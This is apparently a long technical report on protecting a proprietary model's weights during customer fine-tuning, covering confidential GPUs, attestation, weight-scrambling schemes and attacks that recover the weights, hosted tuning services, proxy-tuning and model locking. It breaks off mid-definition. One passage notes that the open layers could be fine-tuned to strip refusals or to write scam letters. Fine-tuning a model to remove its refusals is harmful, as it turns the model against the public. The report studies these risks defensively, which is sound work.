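If the whole model runs in a TEE, the hospital could in principle train every layer, including the ones SOLID freezes, because the gradients never have to leave the secure area. In tests on eight current GPUs, this protection usually slowed training by 11 to 13 percent. Scrambling suits phones and laptops, which have no secure GPUs, but the papers proposing it have mostly treated fine-tuning as an attack to prevent.

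### How the provider releases the key

The provider ships the weights encrypted, and the hospital's machine can't use them until it receives a key. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how this works in the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE:

1. The program that will run the model asks a key broker, the service that controls the decryption key, for a challenge that it can use only once.
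2. The processor, and the GPU if the provider requires it, produce signed evidence. This ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running program, and a fresh key for receiving secrets.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, and checks that the evidence is recent and that nobody has revoked the hardware's credentials.
4. If everything matches the provider's conditions, the broker locks the decryption key so that only this running program can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

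The measurement is a digital fingerprint of the software, so changing one line of code changes the measurement. The challenge prevents anyone from reusing evidence recorded earlier.

The provider still has to decide which programs may have the key, and this is harder for fine-tuning than for ordinary use. If the hospital could run its own training code on the decrypted weights, one extra line could save them to disk. So the provider would have to write the training program, or at least inspect and approve it. The hospital could supply its letters and choose settings such as the LoRA rank, but the provider would have to approve a new version of the program before the hospital could use a different loss function.

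The provider would also have to limit what leaves the TEE. A trained adapter, meaning the small matrices that LoRA adds, contains some information about the hidden weights, because the training program used those weights to compute the adapter's gradients. The provider could keep the adapter inside the TEE too. The hospital would lose little, since the adapter is useless without the model.

NVIDIA has published a design of this kind for running proprietary models on customers' own machines. The provider delivers the model encrypted and keeps exclusive control of the weights, while the customer controls what data goes in and where the answers go. Both can verify that the approved software is running. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* rules out giving the customer unencrypted weights, model keys or model internals. The design describes only inference, so a training service would need its own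 approved program.

### What confidential GPUs cost

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with protection on and off, on a single machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and an Intel processor with TDX. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, but they report the bad results along with the good ones.

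| Work | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, tuned software | 1 | Under 1% |
| Inference, tuned software | 4 | About 1.5% |
| Inference, tuned software | 8 | About 3% |
| Inference, standard software | 1 | 35–39% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% |

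The inference figures are losses in output per second, and the training figures are increases in the time per step. (A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token.)

Protection hardly affects the arithmetic inside a GPU. The slowdown comes from moving data and instructions across encrypted links. With protection on, each instruction from the processor to the GPU took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a simulated step of text generation with about 181 instructions, this made the whole step take 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the instructions into one package, the slowdown fell to 4 percent.

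They attribute all of the training overhead to the GPUs exchanging data with one another. They trained ordinary models and didn't test LoRA, which could have more or less overhead depending on how the hospital sets it up.

If the model fits on one GPU, it doesn't need to exchange data with other GPUs. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or about 35 when QLoRA compresses it to four bits per weight, which leaves plenty of room for training. The hospital's instructions would still run more slowly, but each training instruction usually does far more work than one in text generation, so the delay should matter less.

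Protection could slow a LoRA run on a model split across eight GPUs by more than 13 percent. LoRA skips computing gradients for the frozen weights, which is roughly a third of the arithmetic in full training, but the GPUs still have to pass each layer's results to one another. For the 41-billion-parameter model, protection added 1.85 seconds to a 13.95-second step. If the delay stayed the same while the rest of the step shrank by a third, a rough estimate of the slowdown would be 20 percent, which is still tolerable for a job that a hospital might run a few times a year.

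Very large jobs are harder to judge. If full training takes as much memory per weight as it did for GPT-3, the 397-billion-parameter model that Thomson Reuters started from would need about 2.7 terabytes. Eight B200s have about 1.5, so the job would need several machines. Confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs in different machines, so the data has to take a slower route through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much slower this route is. They also left out the time for attestation and startup, though in a long training run these steps would happen only once.

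Confidential mode also disables the tools that time individual operations on the GPU, because they could leak information about protected memory. An engineer trying to find out why a training run is slow has to rely on measurements from the CPU.

### Can the machine's owner break in?

Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and measured only its speed. But the provider needs protection from whoever controls the machine, and that person can physically open it.

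Attestation fails if an attacker extracts a signing key from a chip, because the broker can't distinguish the attacker's signatures from genuine ones. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential-computing chips, and that OPAQUE refers users to this research without claiming to have solved the problem. The remaining risks listed in Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* include side channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through how long an operation takes. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers on AI models that run on users' devices, reports that numerous studies have found ways around both software and hardware isolation.

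A hospital is unlikely to attack the chips in its own server, but a provider with thousands of customers has to plan for the least trustworthy of them, because one successful extraction would lose the weights for good. Confidential GPUs make theft much harder, but I don't think they protect the weights as well as keeping them in the provider's own building.

### Scrambled weights on an ordinary GPU

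Phones and most personal computers have a TEE only in the CPU, which is far too slow for a large model. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites a roughly 50-fold slowdown for running the whole model there. Scrambling schemes run the heavy multiplication on an ordinary GPU and use the TEE only for light work.

A two-by-two matrix is enough to show the principle. Let W have the rows (3, 5) and (4, 1), and let the input be x = (1, 2), written as a row to the left of W. Then

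xW = (1 × 3 + 2 × 4, 1 × 5 + 2 × 1) = (11, 7)

The provider swaps the two columns before shipping the model, so the user's copy has the rows (5, 3) and (1, 4). The GPU multiplies x by this copy and gets (7, 11). The TEE stores a record of the swap, so it only has to switch the two numbers back to get (11, 7).

Two columns can be ordered in only two ways, but one of Llama3-8B's matrices can have 4,096 columns. The number of ways to order those has about 13,000 digits, so guessing the right order is hopeless.

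The user could still discover the order in this example by comparing (7, 11) with (11, 7), so TransLinkGuard also disguises the numbers. The TEE adds new random noise to each input before it reaches the GPU, then subtracts the effect of the noise from the result.

Zhou and colleagues explain that adding a fully random matrix R to the weights W would hide them very well, but the TEE would have to compute xR to remove R's effect from the output, which is as much work as computing xW. Practical schemes have to use scrambling that takes little computation to undo, and this limits how well they can hide the weights.

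### TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard

In TransLinkGuard, the provider customises the model for the buyer, then scrambles each layer in a different order. The TEE on the buyer's device stores these orders, which the buyer can't read. Scrambling barely affects accuracy. Llama2-7B scored the same with and without it on all four tests, including 42.68 percent on GSM8K, and no model's score changed by more than 0.02 points.

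The buyer gets a finished model, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether buyers could train it further. The design makes this awkward because the order changes at every layer, so the TEE would have to take part in every layer of the backward pass. An adapter on a layer that receives noise would also change the effect of that noise, and the TEE would have to correct for it.

CoreGuard, whose tests of single-skill copying appeared earlier, uses one secret order for the whole upper half of the model. The TEE reorders the data once, at the midpoint, and the scrambled layers above keep it in that order, which greatly reduces traffic. For one new token after a 128-token prompt, Li and colleagues calculate that Llama3-8B needs five transfers totalling about 20 megabytes under CoreGuard, compared with 155 transfers totalling 636 megabytes under TransLinkGuard. At the one gigabyte per second they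 cite for phones, the transfers would take about 0.02 seconds instead of 0.6.

The provider again sets the order, and the TEE holds it. The largest change in accuracy was half a percentage point, on PubMedQA with Llama3-8B. All the scores on that test are multiples of half a point, so it probably had 200 questions and the change was probably a single answer.

The CoreGuard experiments test fine-tuning only as an attack. A thief who trained the locked Llama3-8B on maths problems without the TEE reached only 6.2 percent on GSM8K, about the same as with half the model hidden outright. This is good protection, but the experiments don't measure how well an honest customer could fine-tune the model with the TEE's help.

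An authorised customer might be able to train the upper half. Its layers all use the same scrambled order, so their outputs and gradients are reordered versions of the original ones. An adapter could therefore learn in that order without anyone revealing it. The GPU also has all the scrambled weights it needs to run the backward pass down to the midpoint. To train the lower half, the customer would need gradients from the TEE. If training the upper half worked, it should give the same results as training the upper half of an ordinary model. In the layer-freezing experiments, that was a poor way to improve Llama models' maths.

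### LoREnc: removing the most important part

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) removes part of each weight matrix and returns it through an authorised adapter. It splits each matrix W into a low-rank part L, which captures as much of W as possible, and a remainder, which is shipped to the user.

Suppose W has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its best rank-1 approximation, L, has 4.5 in every entry. The stripped model keeps only the remainder, W − L, which has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). For the input (1, 1), the original matrix gives (9, 9) and the remainder gives (0, 0). An authorised adapter contains L as well as its own update, so adding it to the remainder gives the correct customised weights.

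Ahn and colleagues then remove part of the adapter too. This part serves as the key, and they assume that a TEE on the device protects it. Removing the rank-4 part of Llama 3's matrices raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text by 8,793. With the key and adapter in place, the increase was 0.000. On a smartphone, the extra work added 0.22 percent to the running time of one block of an image generator.

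LoREnc therefore works with adapters at full accuracy, but someone must first train them and then prepare them using the original weights. Ahn and colleagues don't test whether users can train on the protected model. The TEE also has to keep the key hidden while the model runs, because anyone with both the key and the shipped files could add them together to get a complete customised model.

Ahn and colleagues tested how well a thief could repair the stripped image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, by retraining it. They used the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its description. The original scored 0.267 and the stripped version 0.118. Retraining on 10,000 examples raised the score to 0.211, and 100,000 examples raised it to 0.231. The larger run recovered about three-quarters of the lost score after one pass through the data, though Ahn and colleagues describe the result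 as far below the original. A provider would still need to know how much several passes would recover and whether language models are as easy to repair.

### Designs that include training

Some schemes combine a TEE with fine-tuning to protect something other than the base model's weights. In *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025), the owner of specialist data trains an adapter on its own machines, and the adapter then runs in a TEE while the base model runs on an ordinary GPU. On three standard language tests, using GPT-2 Large and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this matched both full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA. It ran 8 to 12 times as fast as doing everything in a processor's TEE. The scheme would protect the hospital's adapter from whoever runs the service, but it leaves the base model's weights exposed.

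*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also protects privately trained adapters. It puts only the most sensitive ones in the TEE, because moving data in and out for all of them takes too long. Like TEESlice, these schemes protect only what a company added to a public model.

*DistilLock* is closer to what the hospital needs. It uses a TEE to let a data owner fine-tune on its own device without receiving the proprietary model. It works by distillation, so the provider would have to accept the customer deliberately learning from its model's outputs.

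### Where scrambling stops working

Several scrambling schemes have leaked enough information for a thief to build a usable copy, especially when the thief has a related public model. Zhou and colleagues looked for a common cause and found that the schemes they studied all use combinations of four basic operations: reordering a matrix, rescaling it, adding a mask that changes only a few entries, and adding a low-rank mask.

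They then showed that this whole family shares a weakness. Their thief has the related public model and less than 1 percent as much task data as the provider used. Even when the provider changes the scrambling every few rounds, as is standard, the thief can build a copy that performs about as well as the original. So combining the same operations in a new way isn't enough to fix the problem.

The affected schemes include recent ones. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reported no loss of accuracy and inference that took 1.49 times as long as normal, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE. Less than a year later, Zhou and colleagues named its method among the vulnerable schemes.

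The CoreGuard paper argues that working out its secret order exactly is computationally infeasible, and that approximating the TEE's work fails in its tests. That may be true, but a thief who wants a useful copy doesn't need the exact order. The paper also focuses on proprietary models with few open alternatives, and the thief in its tests starts from the exposed weights, not from a related public model. A provider with no related public model is in a stronger position than the companies Zhou and colleagues describe.

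Zhou and colleagues also propose a defence, which adds two operations that mix the matrix more thoroughly. In tests on four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, it reduced the copies' average accuracy to about what a thief could achieve without seeing any weights. But they tested it only against their existing attack, not one adapted to the defence, and they say they don't claim it is secure in general.

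The analysis excludes confidential GPUs, which don't need to scramble anything. A hospital with a server room can buy these GPUs, so it has little reason to accept the weaker protection of a scheme built for phones.

### What is on offer

Companies have begun to build the pieces of such a system, mostly for inference. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an encrypted version of Safetensors, a common file format for model weights. Each matrix has its own key, and a master key protects those keys. The file also contains the provider's rules about who may open it, and a key broker enforces them. To save time, a provider can choose to encrypt only some of the matrices.

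Zhu and colleagues demonstrate the format with two popular programs for running models, Transformers and vLLM, and focus on inference. The encryption prevents someone who copies the file without the key from reading the weights. It doesn't by itself prevent an authorised customer from reading them, because an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights into memory that its owner can read. To hide them from the hospital, the provider would have to release the key only to a TEE.

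Cohere's Model Vault uses confidential hardware for both the processor and the GPU. The encrypted version, which became available in September 2026, runs on Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs, and Kerner reports that it costs no more than the standard version. Software on the customer's side checks the attestation before sending anything and refuses to connect if the check fails. Kerner couldn't establish whether the secure environment is verified only when it starts or again for every request.

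This encryption isn't designed to hide Cohere's weights from the customer, and Model Vault seems to offer only inference. Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* lists three kinds of request, none of which trains a model: chat, turning text into lists of numbers for searching, and ranking search results.

The Weight Custody Manifest comes closest to what a provider would need, because it is meant to protect the model from the customer. OPAQUE released it in September 2026 as a developer preview, with a public set of 91 tests. The public demonstration runs the broker and the model's side in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so passing the tests shows the logic works but not that any hardware is secure. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on Intel and AMD servers.

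Pogorelec doesn't say whether the standard supports fine-tuning. The exchange doesn't seem to rule it out, because the broker releases the key to any program the provider has approved, and that could be a training program. A provider could test this by fine-tuning an open-weight model with LoRA on a confidential GPU, then comparing the speed and scores with an ordinary run.

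## What can users customise when the weights stay with the provider?

If the model stays on the provider's machines, the provider doesn't need secure hardware at the customer's site. The customer can ask the provider to train the model, or can steer the unchanged model with a smaller one. Either way the weights stay secret, but the provider decides how much the customer can change and for how long.

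### What a fine-tuning service lets users choose

OpenAI's service is a typical example. The customer uploads a file of prompts, each paired with the response the model should have given. OpenAI's guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The customer picks a base model and a training method, and can set the number of passes through the data, the batch size and a multiplier for the learning rate. OpenAI runs the training and returns a name for the tuned model, which the customer uses in later requests. OpenAI also keeps versions from the last three passes, in case the model got worse towards the end.

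In some cases the customer can also define a reward. The settings in OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference include a reinforcement learning grader, which scores the model's answers during training.

Without the weights, the customer can't inspect the tuned model or move it to another company. OpenAI's guide also doesn't explain which weights the training changes. The learning-rate multiplier scales a rate that OpenAI has chosen. A customer who suspects the rate is too low, as it may have been in SOLID's tests, can raise it without knowing its value.

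OpenAI recommends supervised fine-tuning for classification, nuanced translation, writing in a specific format, and correcting failures to follow instructions. These are mostly matters of form and behaviour, and the list doesn't include learning a body of law or medicine. The service would be well suited to teaching a model the hospital's house style, if the hospital were allowed to upload its letters.

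### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI opened the service in August 2023 with GPT-3.5, and thousands of organisations went on to train hundreds of thousands of models. On 7 May 2026 it told developers that it was winding the service down. The schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations* had three steps:

1. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
2. From 2 July, organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days could not train new ones.
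3. From 6 January 2027, nobody could create new training jobs.

OpenAI has since brought the last date forward to 15 December 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

Existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models they came from. OpenAI has scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for removal on 23 October 2026. It will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, along with all models tuned from them, on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 just before the December deadline will have about a month to use the result, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

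OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster schedule. Customers can't do much about this, because only OpenAI has the weights.

OpenAI told developers by email that it was ending self-serve fine-tuning because fewer customers need it (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). It said newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, and writing a good prompt is now cheaper and faster than training. In the same article, Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, says fine-tuning works but is too expensive, slow and risky compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, says a few specialist companies are training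 models more than ever, while most others now work on the prompts, tools and tests around the model.

Some users objected on OpenAI's forum to its decision to wind down fine-tuning. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asked whether the money and computing spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Another guessed that OpenAI wanted the processors for other work. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one user had tuned a model for a particular profession because general models weren't accurate enough. Another had tuned GPT-4.1 to play a character after prompts and retrieved documents failed to produce a consistent personality. A user in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* thought the decision weakened the main appeal of OpenAI's services.

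These complaints are few, but better instruction-following doesn't give a model private knowledge, and adding that knowledge was the strongest reason to fine-tune. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) also raises the worry that the big companies increasingly train their models around a few uses and their own software. If so, the models may be getting less adaptable just as customers lose the option of retraining them.

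### Who else offers fine-tuning?

In May 2026, Sawers reported that Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI, and that Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Sawers didn't list which versions could be tuned, which matters because a provider may offer tuning only for its older or smaller models. OpenAI's guide, for instance, listed only the GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning.

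Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own terms. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, said that current customers could continue to train those two models. Microsoft had already promised to keep tuned models running for a time after it retires their base models. So how long a tuned model stays available can depend on the company that hosts it as well as the company that made its base model.

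Some services offer fine-tuning only for a single narrow task. Snowflake's *Fine-tuning arctic-extract models (General availability)* (2026) announced tuning for a model that extracts structured information from documents. A hospital could use such a model to extract drug names and doses, but not to draft letters.

### Hosted training of open-weight models

Tinker, the service run by Thinking Machines, gives users far more control over training. Its four basic operations are generating text, computing gradients, updating the weights and saving the state of the training run. Users write the program that calls these operations, including the loss function and any rewards, and Thinking Machines supplies the GPUs.

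The choice of training method can substantially affect how well a fine-tuned model performs. Thinking Machines reports a test in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, learned to use software tools. Its accuracy rose from 42.9 percent to 63.2 percent with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With self-distillation fine-tuning, in which expert examples guide the model as it learns from its own responses, it reached 70.6 percent. Customers of a service with a fixed set of methods can't use self-distillation unless the provider has added it.

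Tinker can be this open because its models are open-weight. They range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters and include OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. If Thinking Machines dropped a model, a customer could download the base weights and repeat the training elsewhere. But Tinker doesn't help a developer that wants to keep its weights secret. It doesn't help our hospital either, because the training examples still have to reach Thinking Machines' servers, even though the company promises never to train its own models on customers' content.

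### Private data on open and closed models

Organisations with sensitive data can also put a few protected examples in a closed model's prompt. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) compared four methods of this kind with training an open model locally, though the closed models it used are now old.

All the methods aimed for differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for every set R of possible results,

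Pr[A(D) in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) in R] + δ

A smaller ε means better privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. At ε = 1, adding or removing one patient's letter could make a given result at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. At ε = 8, which Hanke and colleagues used for most tests, the limit is nearly 3,000 times. That is a weak guarantee, although researchers often use 8.

DP-ICL, one of the closed-model methods, divides the private examples among about 100 prompts. It asks the model each question once with every prompt, counts the answers as votes, and adds noise to the count. PromptPATE, another closed-model method, uses such votes to label public examples and puts the best of them in a single prompt, which is much cheaper to run. DP-OPT uses an open model on the organisation's own computers to write its prompt, so the provider sees only the finished prompt. For the open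 models, Hanke and colleagues used a version of LoRA that limits each example's effect on the gradients and adds noise.

They tested four kinds of text classification, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The costs below cover the adaptation and 10,000 queries:

| Model | Method | Average accuracy (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci (closed) | Prompt without private data | 76.3 | 6.00 |
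| GPT-3 Davinci (closed) | DP-OPT | 81.4 | 8.10 |
| Claude 2.1 (closed) | PromptPATE | 84.5 | 53.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (closed) | DP-ICL | 68.2 | 138.00 |
| RoBERTa Large (open) | Private LoRA | 89.3 | 3.85 |
| Vicuna 7B (open) | Private LoRA | 90.3 | 14.58 |
| Llama3-8B (open) | Private LoRA | 90.2 | 28.38 |

RoBERTa Large has only 355 million parameters, yet it beat every closed model on average. The noise added for privacy isn't the main reason, because GPT-3 Davinci averaged only 82.9 percent even with ordinary examples in the prompt and no privacy protection. LoRA can learn from thousands of examples, while a prompt holds only a few.

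GPT-4 Turbo's low average comes from one task, sorting questions into six types, where it scored 16.2 percent, about the same as guessing. Hanke and colleagues attribute this score to OpenAI's interface, which returned scores for only 20 possible tokens, often too few to include the right label. On the other three tasks, GPT-4 Turbo averages 85.5 percent and Llama3-8B averages 88.0 percent, a much smaller gap than across all four.

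The difference in cost was largest for summarising chat conversations. DP-ICL with GPT-4 Turbo cost $3,419 and scored 33.4 for word overlap with a reference summary. Private LoRA on BART-Large, a small open model already trained to summarise, cost $3.59 and scored 39.1. Learning the dataset's style can raise a model's word overlap score, so BART-Large's summaries may not have been better in other ways.

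Three of the four closed-model methods sent large parts of the private training data to the provider, and all four sent the provider every later query. The fourth, DP-OPT, protected the training data but needed a capable open model on site. Hanke and colleagues point out that an organisation with such a model could train it instead.

Providers can still see the queries sent to an ordinary hosted model, although confidential hardware like Cohere's can now keep prompts from them. The accuracy results are less useful today. Hanke and colleagues compared training with prompting but didn't test the providers' own fine-tuning services, and none of the tasks required legal or medical knowledge. Current closed models are also much stronger than GPT-4 Turbo.

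### Steering a model through its output scores

Proxy-tuning lets users customise a large closed model by fine-tuning a small one themselves. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how to measure the change that fine-tuning makes to the small model's predictions and apply the same change to the large model's predictions.

Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If s is the large model's score for a token, s⁺ the tuned small model's score and s⁻ the untuned small model's score, proxy-tuning replaces s with

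s + (s⁺ − s⁻)

Suppose the hospital wants its letters to use the British name paracetamol, but the large model prefers the American name acetaminophen. To keep the example short, suppose there are only three possible words:

| Word | Large model | Small, tuned | Small, untuned | Difference | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acetaminophen | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| paracetamol | 2 | 3 | 1 | +2 | 4 |
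| aspirin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The large model originally gave acetaminophen a probability of 67 percent and paracetamol 24 percent. The new scores raise paracetamol to 84 percent and lower acetaminophen to 11 percent. Aspirin's score stays the same because training on the hospital's letters did not change the small model's score for it. The user can also multiply the difference by a constant to strengthen or weaken the steering.

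#### How much of the benefit it keeps

Liu and colleagues steered the base version of Llama2-70B with pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, and compared it with versions of the large model that had gone through the training directly. The last column uses the same measure of gain retained as for SOLID:

| Test | Untuned 70B (%) | Tuned 7B alone (%) | Proxy-tuned 70B (%) | Directly tuned 70B (%) | Gain retained (%) |
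|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97 |
| Trivia questions | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98 |
| GSM8K, trained on maths | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76 |
| GSM8K, trained for chat | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53 |
| Short Python functions | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32 |
| Python questions from a help site | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28 |

Proxy-tuning closed an average of 88 percent of the gap between the base and chat versions of Llama2-70B across five measures, including instruction following and maths. Results varied widely by task. Proxy-tuning worked very well for following instructions and answering trivia, but kept less than a third of the gain in code.

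The code results matter most for specialist users. The small code model had extensive further training on programs, which is closer to learning a field than to learning a format. It did better on the help-site questions alone than when it steered the 70-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger-scale general training doesn't help a model that has already specialised. A hospital or law firm should therefore test its small tuned model alone before paying to add a large one.

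"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" also tried to teach recent events to GPT-3.5, a truly closed model. It trained Llama2-7B on news articles and used the resulting change in that model's predictions to adjust GPT-3.5's. On multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 percent. That gain is small, given that the training articles were found by searching for the test questions. Putting the articles in the prompt would probably have helped more.

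#### What the provider has to release

Full proxy-tuning requires the provider to release the scores for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI released only the top five scores for GPT-3.5 and didn't let users continue a partly written answer, so Liu and colleagues could change only one token, the letter of the chosen answer. They urge developers to share output probabilities. But full scores reveal much more per query than text does, which would make a distillation attack easier, so a provider that hides its weights to prevent copying has good reason to refuse.

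The original method also needs the large and small models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting predictions about tokens into predictions about bytes, the units computers use to store text. A pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 models could then steer Llama-3.1-8B, which is from a different model family. The combination consistently beat both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model.

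As with offsite-tuning, the hospital could keep its training letters on site but would have to send each new patient's details to the provider. An installation on the hospital's own premises, such as the one AWS now sells for Claude, would avoid this if the provider agreed to release the scores there.

### Uploading a small model instead of data

In Llamdex, the customer's small model runs inside the provider's large one. *Model-based Large Language Model Customization as Service* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2024; published at EMNLP in November 2025) describes the method, which is designed for data in tables. In one example, the task is to predict who survived the Titanic from its passenger list.

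1. The customer trains a small predictor on the private table, with differential privacy if required.
2. The customer uploads the predictor and a description of the columns, such as an age from 0 to 100 and a ticket class of 1, 2 or 3.
3. The provider invents random rows that fit the description, and a language model writes a question about each.
4. The provider uses these questions to train two connecting modules. One turns a question into a row of numbers for the predictor, and the other turns the prediction into a form that the large model can use.
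5. The provider inserts the predictor and its connectors between two layers of the large model, whose own weights stay frozen.

When a user asks about a ten-year-old in third class, the first connector extracts the age (10) and the class (3), the predictor estimates whether the child survived, and the large model puts the answer into words. This setup keeps the real table hidden from the provider and the large model's weights hidden from the customer.

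The tests used Mistral-7B and four public datasets. These are the accuracies without added privacy noise, in percent:

| Method | Titanic survival | Wine quality | Bank marketing | Nursery applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Mistral-7B | 62.36 | 20.59 | 63.35 | 31.71 |
| LoRA on the real data | 62.14 | 31.38 | 81.24 | 37.40 |
| Predictor as an outside tool | 51.46 | 40.63 | 85.32 | 32.10 |
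| Llamdex | 75.51 | 41.42 | 87.94 | 51.69 |

Llamdex beat LoRA on all four datasets, with the largest gap, 14 points, on the nursery data. With differential privacy at ε = 2, it also beat two methods that upload artificial data by 26 points on the wine data.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. About 62 percent of the passengers in the usual Titanic dataset died, so a model could match the LoRA score by always answering "no", and the LoRA model seems to have learned nothing from its training. In the bank data, roughly 88 percent of customers turned down the bank's offer. A second version of Llamdex, which used a different kind of predictor, also scored exactly 87.94 on this data, so both versions may have answered "no" every time. The Titanic and nursery results are better evidence that Llamdex works.

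Wu and colleagues also checked whether an attacker could tell which passengers were in the training data. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, random guessing would correctly identify 10 percent of them. The attack identified 13 percent without differential privacy and 5.9 percent with ε = 1. It barely worked even on the unprotected model, so the test gives little evidence about how well differential privacy would protect against a better attack.

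Llamdex took about twice as long to answer as the untuned model, but was 29 times as fast as Mistral-7B calling the predictor as an outside tool. To call it, Mistral-7B had to write out the predictor's input values, and it seems to have often got them wrong. Current models are far better at calling tools, so a hospital with a program that predicts readmissions could probably keep it on its own computers and let the model call it.

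Wu and colleagues tested Llamdex only on tables and with a single predictor, so it can't yet learn from a hospital's letters. Like offsite-tuning, it protects the training data but not the questions users ask later.

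## Can published weights be made to limit fine-tuning?

Hiding layers makes a model harder to copy, but it doesn't control what users train the open layers to do. With SOLID, a law firm can train Llama2-70B to sort contracts, and a fraudster could train the same layers on scam letters, because the training works the same way whatever the text is about.

### Why preventing theft doesn't prevent misuse

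A thief has to recover the hidden layers, or something close to them, to run the model without the provider, but a customer who only wants to misuse the model can leave them hidden because the customer's copy already runs with them.

The two problems also need different measurements. A low distillation ratio doesn't show what a paying customer can train the original to do. Gain retained is a better measure of that, but a high figure is good only if the training is harmless. Huang and colleagues measured it for six harmless kinds of work, and nobody seems to have measured it for harmful ones. It would probably be high for those too, because refusing a dangerous request is largely a learned way of responding, and the results in law and finance suggest that the layers SOLID leaves open can easily learn new ones.

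A provider needs some control over the training to limit misuse. A provider that runs the fine-tuning can inspect the examples, and one that ships the whole model in a TEE could build a check into the approved training program. With SOLID, the provider loses this control because customers train the open layers with their own software. The secure area could in principle check the text, since all of it passes through the hidden bottom layer. But Huang and colleagues don't propose this, and it would add work to hardware that is already slow.

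Keeping some layers hidden can still help a developer release a model cautiously. Casper and colleagues discuss splitting a model between the user's machine and the developer's server as a stage before full release. The developer can then watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Once all the weights are public, nobody can check what users train on, so any restriction has to be built into the weights.

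### What counts as a lock?

One such restriction, which researchers call model locking, makes all fine-tuning more expensive. A simple lock rescales the weights. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 2 and the next multiplies the result by 3, so an input of 1 gives 6. If the developer changes the weights to 0.02 and 300, the output is still 6.

The two versions train very differently, though. With a gradient of −1 at the output and a learning rate of 0.01, one training step changes the original's weights to 2.03 and 3.02 and raises its output slightly, to 6.13. In the rescaled version, the first weight's gradient is −300, so the same step raises that weight from 0.02 to 3.02 and the output to 906.

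This lock is useless against anyone who looks at the weights, because the imbalance is obvious and easy to correct. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, therefore require a lock to work even when users know exactly how the developer made it. Let C(f → p) be the lowest cost, in GPU-hours, of training the original model f to reach performance p on some task. A locked model g has a cost factor of κ if, for every task and every level of performance,

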